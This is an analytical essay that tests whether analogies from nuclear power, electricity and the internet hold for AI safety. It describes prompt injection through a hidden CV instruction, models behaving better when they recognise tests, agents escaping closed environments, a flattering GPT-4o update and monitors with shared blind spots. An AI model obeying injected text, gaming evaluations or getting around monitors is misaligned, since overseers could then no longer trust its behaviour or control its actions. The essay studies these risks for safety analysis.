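Electricity and AI are both used in almost every industry. Very different uses of electricity can share the same danger. A toaster and a factory motor can both overheat a wire, and the same sort of fuse protects against both. The dangers of AI vary much more with its use. A wrong diagnosis, a fraudulent email and faulty software have no common measure like current, so no single device can stop them all. This weakens the case for one general standard, though separate standards for medicine, banking and transport could still work.

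A more serious difference is that many of these uses depend on the same few models. Makrehchi observes that AI use spreads widely while production stays concentrated, and that safety incidents can now spread around the world in hours. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when one flaw exposed huge numbers of computers at once. If thousands of companies build on one model, a flaw in it may likewise expose all of them.

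This also affects insurance. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to read scans, and each has a 1% chance per year of a fault that costs $1 million. On average, the insurer pays $10 million a year. If the faults are independent, claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so the insurer can set aside a modest reserve and learn from about ten accidents a year. Now suppose all the hospitals use the same model, so a fault occurs at all of them at once. The average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It may be unable to pay, and it will have had no small accidents to learn from. Merrill's backers were in a better position because fires in different mills were mostly independent.

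An automatic stop could spread such a failure, as the relays did in 2003. If a developer had to switch off a model that hospitals, banks and software companies relied on, this would harm people the original fault had not affected. Many customers would turn to a rival model at once, and it might fail too if it had too little spare capacity. Hospitals would be better protected if they kept a second model ready or had staff who could do the work without one. Switching the model off would still be right if it were dangerous enough, but the developer might hesitate longer because so many people depended on it.

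One remedy for shared failures is to have more models from more developers. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this, which is partly why they support the open release of models. They acknowledge that the same policy could make a superintelligent system harder to control, if one ever existed. Spare equipment rarely created new dangers in nuclear power or electricity, but with AI, the policy that best prevents a shared failure could also give more people access to a dangerous capability.

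### What the history supports

For particular uses of AI, the analogy passes Bartha's test. Where harm is quick, traceable and easy to interrupt, testing and standards can probably reduce it, as they did with wiring. But this doesn't show that standards will meet the dangers of AI. Electrical standards came from insurers who were losing money and could refuse coverage, and nobody has yet shown that AI has an equally effective counterpart. The Knight First Amendment Institute concedes that governments have invested too little in resilience, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended against AI-assisted attacks.

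For dangers in the system itself, a critical difference is that there is no dependable way to interrupt a capable AI agent, at least for now. Shared dependence on a few models is a counteracting cause. The history of the grid suggests that people can manage this dependence through spare capacity and enforceable rules for the whole network, which local protection cannot replace.

The same history gives good support to the warning that AI will do harm before adequate standards exist. Engineers learned what to test for largely from fires and deaths, and the asbestos case shows that they could overlook a danger for decades even while testing carefully. AI developers also learn from failures they did not foresee. But most electrical accidents destroyed one building or killed one person, so society could survive them while engineers learned. How much harm an AI failure does depends on how many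 people rely on the same system.

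## Does the internet's practice of repair after release carry over to AI?

Developers released the internet's software with many faults and repaired them as people found them. According to the internet argument, AI developers can do the same. The comparison comes naturally to anyone who, like Makrehchi, sees AI as the latest in a series of computing revolutions, after personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. The argument could mean that developers can repair many faults after release, or that they can repair faults so dependably that they needn't find the worst ones beforehand. Only the second claim would justify releasing a system that might be very dangerous.

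### From the Morris worm to automatic updates

On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a program named after the Cornell graduate student who wrote it, began to copy itself across the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. It exploited flaws in common software and guessed weak passwords. It destroyed nothing, but its copies used so much computing power that many machines became unusable. Newspapers reported 6,000 infected computers. According to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, that number came from assuming that a tenth of the machines at every site were infected, as at MIT. A Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more likely.

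Nobody was in charge of the response. Some sites disconnected themselves, which kept the worm out but also cut them off from news about repairs. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Even so, university experts cleared the worm from most sites within two days. Programmers at Berkeley, who distributed a version of the Unix operating system, also published repairs within two days, and the manufacturer Sun Microsystems took five. More than a month later, several other companies reportedly still had no repair.

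On 14 November the Pentagon's research agency founded the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, to coordinate the response to future attacks. It began with a centre of five people and more than a hundred specialists on call, and it could only make recommendations. It later built channels to about 800 software developers so it could warn them privately of new flaws.

Deciding how much to tell the public was harder. GAO pointed out that a published repair also shows intruders where the flaw is, so they may exploit it before everyone has installed the repair. Berkeley had sent out a repair for a different flaw in October 1988. Over the next two months intruders used that flaw to enter Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where one supplier had not yet produced a repair, and the Mitre Corporation, which had repaired many of its computers but not the one they entered. Secrecy also had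 a drawback, because a company could leave a flaw alone if its customers didn't know about it. In 2000 CERT compromised by normally publishing a flaw 45 days after learning of it, whether or not the manufacturer was ready.

Users still had to install the repairs. In 2003 Microsoft began to release security updates on a fixed day each month (Microsoft, *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday*, 2023). Other developers stopped relying on users to install updates. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), Duebendorfer and Frei used Google's server records to measure how quickly people updated four web browsers. After three weeks, 97% of Chrome users had the latest version, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera, according to SC Media's *Chrome most updated browser*. Chrome updated itself without asking, while Opera users had to reinstall the whole program.

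### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, a program that made the data on infected computers unreadable. It demanded a ransom, but paying was pointless because the attackers had kept no record of the codes needed to restore the data. They had hidden NotPetya in updates to a Ukrainian tax program, so the attack arrived through a system for delivering repairs. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains that it then spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and the drug company Merck could not fill orders for some vaccines.

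*Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021) estimates the total damage at $10 billion. Eight large companies reported combined losses of about $1.8 billion, and Crosignani and colleagues conservatively estimate that those companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion.

Microsoft had published a repair for the main flaw more than three months before the NotPetya attack. Many companies reportedly put off such updates for fear of disrupting their other software. Repairing most computers was not enough, because NotPetya could take passwords from an unrepaired computer and use them to enter repaired ones. A company that matched Chrome's 97% would still have left about 30 of every 1,000 computers unrepaired.

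The worm and NotPetya suggest that successful repair depended on four conditions. People had to survive the harm to learn from it. Engineers had to find the fault and correct it. The correction had to reach the affected computers, which often didn't happen in 2017. And defenders had to work about as fast as attackers, so that repairs didn't always arrive after the attack.

The first condition held in 2017 partly because NotPetya didn't hit the banks that its victims' customers relied on. Those customers used their savings and borrowed from the banks, so they avoided cutting jobs or investment. Liberty Street Economics notes that the outcome might have been much worse if the attack had hit those banks too.

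### Can a correction reach every copy?

Many people use AI models that run on the developer's own computers. In one respect these hosted models are easier to repair than the software of 1988, because the developer can replace a model for everybody at once, which even Chrome could not do. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to restore the earlier version three days after the update, and users did not have to install anything.

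Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, it can't delete them from other people's computers, even if it later publishes a better version.

People who owned faulty computers usually wanted them repaired, because the fault left their owners open to attack. But if a model's fault is that it will help someone commit a crime, a criminal who has a copy wants to keep the fault. Automatic updates would not solve this, since he could disconnect the computer or undo the correction, much as researchers removed the safety features of Llama 2 Chat. The people at risk are his victims, who have no access to his copy.

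Open models are also only months behind closed ones. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That December the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to eight months. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its hosted model can restrict it the same day, but by these estimates somebody may publish an open model with that ability within a year. That would leave society a year at most to strengthen its defences, and some defences, such as those against new biological weapons, take longer to build.

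Supporters of open release can also cite the history of the internet. Berkeley gave its customers the source code, so a skilled administrator could correct a flaw without waiting for the company. The staff at Livermore had no source code for some of their computers and had to wait, and the intruders got in before a fix arrived. Published weights likewise let outside researchers study and adapt a model, but they are less useful for repair than source code because nobody can find the mistake by reading them.

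### Correcting a line and changing a behaviour

Software engineers have sometimes eliminated a whole type of fault. In the 1990s they learned that many websites mixed visitors' text with the site's own database commands, so an attacker could type a command instead of a name and steal or alter the records. This attack, called SQL injection after the language of the commands, peaked around 2010. Engineers largely ended it by sending commands and visitors' text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

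Language models have a fault that looks similar, called prompt injection, in which the model treats data as an instruction. For example, a company might ask a model to judge job applications, and the model might obey a sentence that an applicant hid in his CV telling it to approve him. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the resemblance is dangerous. He had met experienced colleagues who expected the old remedy to work. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, whoever wrote it. Developers can train it to give the company's instructions priority, but David C thinks they may never be able to eliminate the fault.

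The success against SQL injection depended on a separation that language models lack. In Bartha's terms, this difference is critical for the conclusion that developers can eliminate prompt injection, but not for the conclusion that they can limit the harm. David C recommends giving a model no more power than the least trusted person whose text it reads. For instance, a model that reads emails from strangers should not be able to do anything that its owner wouldn't let a stranger do. He adds that a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for that task.

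Prompt injection is only one example of how repairing a model differs from repairing a program. A programmer can often trace an error to a few lines and see why they cause it, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, and no single weight contains the mistake. Developers usually correct the behaviour by training the model further on examples of what they want. This changes many weights at once and can alter behaviour unrelated to the examples. In a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time on a set of unrelated questions.

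Repairs to ordinary software can have side effects too. One manufacturer told GAO that it needed about twelve versions of each repair for its different machines, and had to check that none created a new flaw. But a programmer who makes a program reject passwords longer than 100 characters can often prove that it will reject all of them. A developer who trains a model to refuse a request can only test many wordings of it, and an attacker may find another that the model still answers. OpenAI's tests missed how much a new version of GPT-4o flattered people, and the company went back to the previous version. That remedy works only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault.

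### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

AI can also change how fast people find and exploit faults in ordinary software. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It had also tested the first model to complete a task that would normally require an expert with ten years' experience. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to do most of the work of trying to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The OpenAI agents that reached outside systems in 2026 showed that a model may use such skills without being told to attack.

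Defenders can use the same skills. In August 2025, the Pentagon's research agency held a competition in which AI systems searched widely used software for 63 flaws that the organisers had inserted. The systems found 54 of these and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software. Developers have an advantage because they can search their own programs before release and remove flaws before attackers can exploit them.

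For software already in use, the outcome depends on how long users take to install a repair and how long attackers take to work out how to use the flaw. Suppose that 1,000 computers are running flawed software when its developer publishes a repair. The next table shows, for two rates of installation, how many are still exposed when attackers have worked out how to use the flaw.

| Time attackers need | Half the remaining computers repaired each week | Half the remaining computers repaired each day |
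|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 63 | 0 |
| 1 week | 500 | 8 |
| 1 day | 906 | 500 |

If AI shortens the attackers' work from four weeks to one and installation stays as slow as before, eight times as many computers are exposed. Writing fixes faster helps only if people also install them faster, and companies that put off updates in 2017 did so for reasons that AI doesn't remove. A hospital still has to check that an update won't disable its scanners, and some old devices can't receive updates. AI therefore probably helps attackers more in the short run wherever installation is slow, but it may help defenders more in the long run if developers use it to find most flaws before release.

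These considerations support at least a modest form of the pessimistic analogy. To show that attackers will exploit some of AI's faults before anyone repairs them, a critic needs only faults that are known, useful to attackers and slow to correct. Prompt injection already fits that description, and David C expects that a wave of breaches like the one before 2010 may follow if companies build AI into their products carelessly. The analogy gives much less support to a prediction of catastrophe, because people recovered from the internet's worst attacks so far.

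### Should developers release AI gradually?

In 2019 OpenAI, worried about misuse, released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. It released the largest after finding no strong evidence that people had misused the others. OpenAI has since made gradual release, which it calls iterative deployment, part of its approach to safety. It argues that people learn to make a technology safe by using it. Real users find faults that testers miss, as they did with GPT-4o, and small steps give society time to adapt. If developers kept their models secret until they were sure of them, the public would eventually face a much more capable system without any practice.

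Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this method fails for an AI capable enough to kill everyone. Its developers would have to succeed on the first attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. They also doubt that lessons from weaker systems will carry over, since those systems could not have overpowered their developers even if they had tried.

The risk of relying on repair after release depends heavily on whether people can recover from errors. Suppose developers release twenty models, each with a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. On average, there will be two such accidents to learn from. If one accident in twenty is irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible accident is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. If half of accidents are irreversible, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This calculation leaves out any improvement between releases, which supporters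 of gradual release are counting on. But that improvement requires recoverable accidents to come first and to resemble the irreversible ones closely enough for people to learn how to prevent them.

The Morris worm was close to an ideal warning because it caused wide alarm but no lasting damage. The damage was limited largely because of how its author had written it. Experts told GAO that with slight changes it could have erased files or gone unnoticed for weeks. Even this warning had a limited effect. GAO recommended a central body for internet security, and later recorded that the White House science office did not intend to set one up. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who analysed the worm in 1988, writes in CERIAS's *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023) that people have still not fully heeded its lessons. Programmers still make some of the mistakes that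 the worm exploited, and many organisations hide break-ins. He sees a similar attitude among people who deploy AI and deny responsibility for its errors and misuse.

Gradual release is therefore easiest to defend when developers can reverse each step and are likely to act on what they learn. A company can offer a hosted model to a few testers, then to more customers, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. For faults that do limited harm before someone notices them, the internet analogy passes Bartha's test, and hosting strengthens it. The analogy fails if a single error could do irreversible harm, even if the company can switch the model off the same day. Publishing the weights is also irreversible, so a developer who plans to publish them has good reason to wait until the hosted version has been in use long enough for people to find its faults.

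## Which differences between AI and past technologies matter for safety?

Hatz collects the differences that critics raise against the comparison between AI and nuclear technology: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private organisations develop much of it, experts disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. All of these differences are real, but the list does not show which arguments they damage. Listing differences would be enough under David Hume's rule that whenever two cases depart from similarity, "you diminish proportionably the evidence", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. Textbooks still teach a version of this rule, in which more differences make a weaker analogy.

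The four cases support a narrower rule, which follows from Bartha's model. A difference matters to a safety argument if it removes something the protecting cause depended on or adds a counteracting cause. For example, no theory predicts how AI fails, and this seriously weakens the nuclear power argument. It weakens the electricity argument less, because a fuse works even if nobody knows what caused the overload.

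By this rule, even an obvious difference may not matter. Unlike a reactor, AI gives off no radiation. But radiation makes reactor accidents harmful and did nothing to make them rare, so its absence is not evidence about whether engineering and licensing can keep AI under control.

### The main differences

The table below tests each difference against a strong conclusion about AI that people draw from each past technology. For nuclear power, the conclusion is that engineering and licensing can keep the most capable AI systems under control. For nuclear weapons, it is that the threat of sabotage can deter states from dangerous AI projects. For electricity, it is that standards will deal with the dangers of AI. For the internet, it is that developers can repair faults reliably enough that they needn't find the worst ones before release.

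A difference is "critical" if AI lacks something the protecting cause depended on and no substitute is known. It is "weakening" if it counts against the conclusion without defeating it, and "favourable" if it makes protection easier. "Irrelevant" also covers cases where the earlier technology was like AI in that respect.

| Difference | Nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | Electricity | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
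| AI agents pursue goals | Critical | Weakening | Critical | Weakening |
| People can copy a model | Weakening | Weakening | Weakening | Critical |
| AI has very many uses | Weakening | Critical | Weakening | Irrelevant |
| Private companies develop AI | Irrelevant | Weakening | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| AI develops quickly | Weakening | Weakening | Weakening | Unknown |
| Nobody fully understands how models work | Critical | Critical | Weakening | Critical |
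| AI helps to build AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Developers can rerun a situation exactly | Favourable | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| AI is not radioactive | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

Several of these marks are open to dispute. Goal-directed behaviour defeats the arguments from reactors and wiring because an agent may get around barriers and automatic stops. It only weakens the argument from deterrence, because a threat can still discourage a government from deliberately seeking dominance, though not an agent that nobody told to attack. It also weakens the internet argument, because a developer can withdraw a hosted agent once a fault appears, though the agent may already have done something irreversible.

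Spies copied nuclear secrets too, so copying is less peculiar to AI than it seems. Hatz cites Toby Ord's work on how Soviet spying undermined the Manhattan Project's security. But anyone with stolen designs still needed the material to build a bomb. For the internet argument, copying is critical only if the developer publishes the weights. If the developer hosts the model instead, the difference from ordinary software is good for safety.

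AI's wide range of uses and the poor understanding of how models work are both critical for deterrence, because rivals may be unable to tell or agree which projects are dangerous. Neither difference would matter for a treaty that only limited the size of training runs.

Private development of AI is irrelevant to licensing, because governments already license private companies to run nuclear reactors. But it weakens deterrence, because a threat against a state works only if the state can restrain its companies.

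AI's speed of development weakens most of the arguments, because reactor engineering, nuclear strategy and electrical standards all took decades to mature. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, in which even safety work can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The effect of speed on the internet argument is unknown, because AI helps people both exploit faults and repair them faster.

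Adding up the marks in a column would repeat Mill's mistake, since a single critical difference is enough to defeat a conclusion.

### Can AI's part in building AI sustain itself?

Electric machines help make electrical equipment, and engineers use computers to design computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that most technologies arguably have feedback loops like these. AI would be different if its loop became strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

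The AI companies' own measurements show that AI's part in AI research and development is growing fast. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work at the company in August, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale used, which has six levels and comes from Epoch AI, "leads" is the second-highest level, at which the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% of the work was at or above the next level down, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at the top level, where AI works without people.

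IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic produced the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation, so Claude was grading work that Claude had done. The scale also exaggerates sudden change, because a kind of work counts fully as soon as it reaches the next level. If many kinds of work were just below that level in February, a modest improvement could account for much of the jump.

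Other measurements avoid the problem of levels but are narrower. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times. But the model does not have to choose the goal or the measure of success in this test. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much as they could without it. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

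OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene at least once, and that little of the agents' work was high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

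Speeding up one part of research speeds up the whole by less. Suppose that writing code takes half the time of a project and that AI makes it eight times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 0.56, of its former time, so it finishes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would finish only twice as fast. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because Claude now produces so much code that human review is the slowest step.

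Cunningham and colleagues, a group led from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to work out how strong the whole loop is. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computing power, and more capable models help researchers to find better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

1. **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1.
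2. **The gain in research effort from a more capable model.** Cunningham and colleagues express this as the proportional gain for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. There is hardly any direct evidence about it.
3. **The gain in capability from better algorithms.** A model gains about 6.5 points when efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1, which requires the second number to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues compared two models 16 points apart, assuming that the older one gave researchers no help and the newer one quadrupled their output. Since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, each point raised output by about 9%, and the product was about 0.56.

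The threshold has the same form as the one for a nuclear chain reaction. If a loop's strength stayed below the threshold, at 0.56, it would still multiply the long-run growth that comes from adding researchers and chips by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3.

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and its result depends heavily on the inputs. The next table repeats the calculation with two other figures that they cite. One is a twofold gain in output, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers. The other is an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Everything else stays the same.

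| Gain in researchers' output | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the two higher figures together pass the threshold, and both may be too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research effort has probably grown faster lately than the calculation assumes, which would make the return to research lower than calculated. The evidence so far is therefore against self-sustaining acceleration, but not strongly enough to rule it out for the next few years. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger.

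Several things could hold it back. New algorithms have to be tested in experiments, which require chips no matter how good the ideas are. Some improvements are also limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. AI may also become much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as speeding up code, without improving as much at its other work.

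If the loop sustained itself, it could be critical for all four arguments, since each depends on people having time to notice a fault, agree on a rule or install a repair. Even a weaker loop adds a counteracting cause, because AI is also taking over some of the checking. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it was carried out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further review, and people saw about 50 of them.

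Anthropic found that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But if copies of similar models write the code, review it and monitor the result, a blind spot they share could get past every check, much as a single flaw could open several barriers around an agent. Human review slows this process but provides a different kind of check, so a company that removes it to move faster may also remove a protection.

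### Which differences make AI easier to keep safe?

Developers can put an AI model in the same situation as often as they like, change one decision and see what happens, which nobody can do with the night of the Chernobyl accident. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in June 2026, researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions at which a person had taken a wrong turn. They showed several versions of Claude everything up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's choice to the person's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

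This test of research judgement favoured the models because the researchers had picked moments when people made mistakes. But developers could use the same method to test safety, for example by replaying the moment before an agent left its closed environment to see whether a repaired model leaves again.

Repeated testing can also provide evidence about rare failures that the nuclear industry could never collect. If a system fails once in a million runs, the chance of three million runs without a failure is about *e*⁻³, or 5%. Passing three million independent tests would therefore be good evidence that a model's failure rate is below one in a million. By comparison, all the world's reactors had run for only about 15,000 reactor-years by 2012. The evidence would apply only to situations like those tested, and only if the model did not behave better because it recognised the tests.

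Looking inside the model may help with that last problem. Engineers at Three Mile Island did not see the damaged core until they lowered a camera into it three years after the accident. AI developers, by contrast, can record every number inside a model while it runs, although they understand only a little of what the numbers mean. In one method, researchers compare the model's internal activity when it reads a situation that looks like a test with its activity when it reads one that looks real. The average difference seems to represent "this is a test". They can then subtract that difference while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes.

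Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed patterns inside the model that were linked to recognising tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising them. Pump inspectors have no equivalent method and don't need one, because pumps can't recognise tests. The method has considerable limits. Suppressing a pattern may disturb other things in the model, and the model may recognise tests in ways the researchers did not find. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. Such research can already help find a suspected fault, but nobody can yet examine a model's internal workings and list everything it might do.

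The third advantage, that AI may be able to help with research on its own safety, has no precedent in earlier technologies such as reactors and power lines. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope AI will produce a breakthrough in AI safety as it takes over more research. In April 2026, Anthropic tested a small version of this idea by asking agents based on Claude to work out how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. This problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

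The experiment scored each method by how much it closed a fixed gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when it learned from correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would have closed half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the actual gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

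The last limit is serious because a safety method that works only on small models is of little use. The fixed scale matters too. The researchers could score the agents because they already had the correct answers, but nobody has such answers for how a future system will behave in unforeseen situations. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research whose results are easy to check. If they are right, AI may speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, which could make AI harder to keep safe overall.

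The balance also depends on what companies ask their agents to do. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the part that AI agents used. The company cautions that safety research often needs more time than computing power, so these shares may understate its safety effort.

Companies that plan to leave safety research to future AI systems also assume they will have time to use them. Hatz reports, however, that Ord concluded from the Manhattan Project that the leader would have little time to spend on safety before rivals caught up. Ord expected key ideas to leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, which would keep rivals close behind.

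### What would settle the open questions?

The remaining features of the earlier technologies, which AI may or may not share, make up the neutral analogy. The next table lists the ones that the four arguments most depend on, each with an observation that would help settle whether AI shares it.

| Feature of the earlier technology | Unknown for AI | Observation that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
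| A reactor's barriers did not usually fail together | Whether barriers around a capable agent fail separately | Stronger and stronger agents attack the same barriers, and testers record whether one flaw opens several |
| A pump works the same during an inspection | Whether a model behaves as well in use as in tests | Rates of misbehaviour in tests, in real use and with recognition of tests suppressed |
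| Small electrical accidents taught engineers what to fix | Whether small AI accidents give warning of large ones | Incident reports that show whether serious failures followed minor ones of the same kind |
| Engineers could often carry a software repair over to later versions | Whether safety methods keep working on more capable models | Developers apply one method, unchanged, to several models in succession |
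| People controlled how fast the technology improved | Whether AI's part in building AI can sustain its own acceleration | The gain in research from each new model, measured against the threshold |
| States could recognise a nuclear attack | Whether states can recognise a dangerous AI project | Inspectors classify projects whose real purpose a referee already knows |

Most of these observations can give stronger evidence of a problem than of safety. If a single flaw opens three barriers, the barriers are not independent. A hundred failed attacks would not prove that they are independent, because the failures show only that agents of that strength did not find such a flaw.

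Answering the question about acceleration requires data that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much AI companies spend on running AI to do research. They ask the companies to publish this, along with how fast their algorithms improve and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The best evidence would come from experiments that randomly assigned newer models to some research teams and older models to others, then compared their progress. Outsiders may soon be able to check some of the figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators about the same access to its systems and data as its employees have.

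People recovered from the worst accidents with reactors, power grids and the internet, but nobody knows whether they could recover from the worst failure of a very capable AI system. There is no safe way to test this directly, because the test would be the failure itself. The evidence has to come from smaller incidents, including how much harm they do as systems become more capable and how long people take to stop them.

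## What should we conclude when the comparisons disagree?

People who compare AI with nuclear power and people who compare it with the internet may give opposite advice about AI even if both describe the earlier technology correctly. Bartha's test for prima facie plausibility does not prevent this, because it applies to one argument at a time, and arguments for incompatible conclusions can both pass. Both conclusions are then worth investigating, but a company or government that has to decide now can act on only one.

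### Ranking rival analogies

According to a common textbook guideline, an argument by analogy is stronger when other analogies support the same conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such guidelines as helpful but often too vague to give much insight, and this one doesn't cover analogies that conflict. The entry adds that an analogy can stop giving people a reason to take its conclusion seriously when a rival analogy is clearly better.

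Bartha's five determinants of plausibility suggest that one argument is clearly better than a rival if it does at least as well on every determinant and better on at least one. Two arguments conflicted in this way in the research on aflatoxins, where results in rats suggested a danger to people and results in mice did not. The mice had a protection that people lack, so the mouse results gave no reason to think people were safe, and nobody averaged them with the rat results to estimate the danger to people.

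The determinants can't rank every pair of arguments. Engineers can explain the safety of reactors better than anyone can explain how the internet has survived its faults, so nuclear power offers the stronger prior association. But AI is software that developers can often change remotely, which gives it more in common with the internet. Each argument is stronger on one determinant, and Bartha gives no rule for weighing the determinants against each other. People can still compare the two arguments on a specific question, because they then know which causes matter.

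### When agreement adds little

When several comparisons agree, we may be inclined to count each one as separate evidence. Botting (2017) argues in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies* that an argument by analogy does become stronger as the cases multiply. Philosophers commonly accept this for observed cases, such as drug trials in several species. Botting thinks it also holds for imagined cases, and he explains it by treating each case as evidence that helps confirm the conclusion.

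Analogies that share an assumption add little to one another, just as witnesses add little if they all heard the story from the same person. The reassuring arguments from nuclear power, electricity and the internet all rest on the assumption that people survive the early failures and can learn from them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.5 chance that this is true of AI. If it is, one analogy gives a 0.8 chance that people can keep AI safe, and each further analogy halves the remaining doubt. If it isn't, the chance is 0.3 however many analogies there are.

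| Analogies that agree | Chance of safety if the assumption is true | Overall chance of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.625 |
| Any number | Less than 1 | Less than 0.65 |

Even a thousand analogies could not raise the overall chance to 0.65. Evidence about the assumption can raise it further. If an investigation raised the chance that the assumption is true from 0.5 to 0.8, the overall chance with a single analogy would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

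In the debate about publishing AI models, some people compare AI research to open science, in which researchers share what they find, and others compare it to computer security, in which publishing a flaw lets defenders repair it. Both comparisons favour publication. Maas, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, warns that people relying on either one may misjudge whether a new AI capability helps attackers more than defenders. If it does, both comparisons fail for the same reason, so their agreement supports publication little more than either does alone.

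### What archaeologists do with moderate analogies

Archaeologists often interpret objects whose makers left no explanation by comparing them with similar objects that living people use. In one disputed case, they compared ancient rock art with images made by the San, hunter-gatherer peoples of southern Africa. As Bartha explains, the San have used certain images to represent religious ideas and hallucinations, and archaeologists inferred that similar ancient images had the same purpose. They drew this inference about art made by the San's own ancestors about 3,000 years ago, and about European cave art that is at least 20,000 years old. The first inference relies on a tradition having lasted within one culture. No such tradition links the San to Europe's cave painters, so archaeologists need a different basis for the second.

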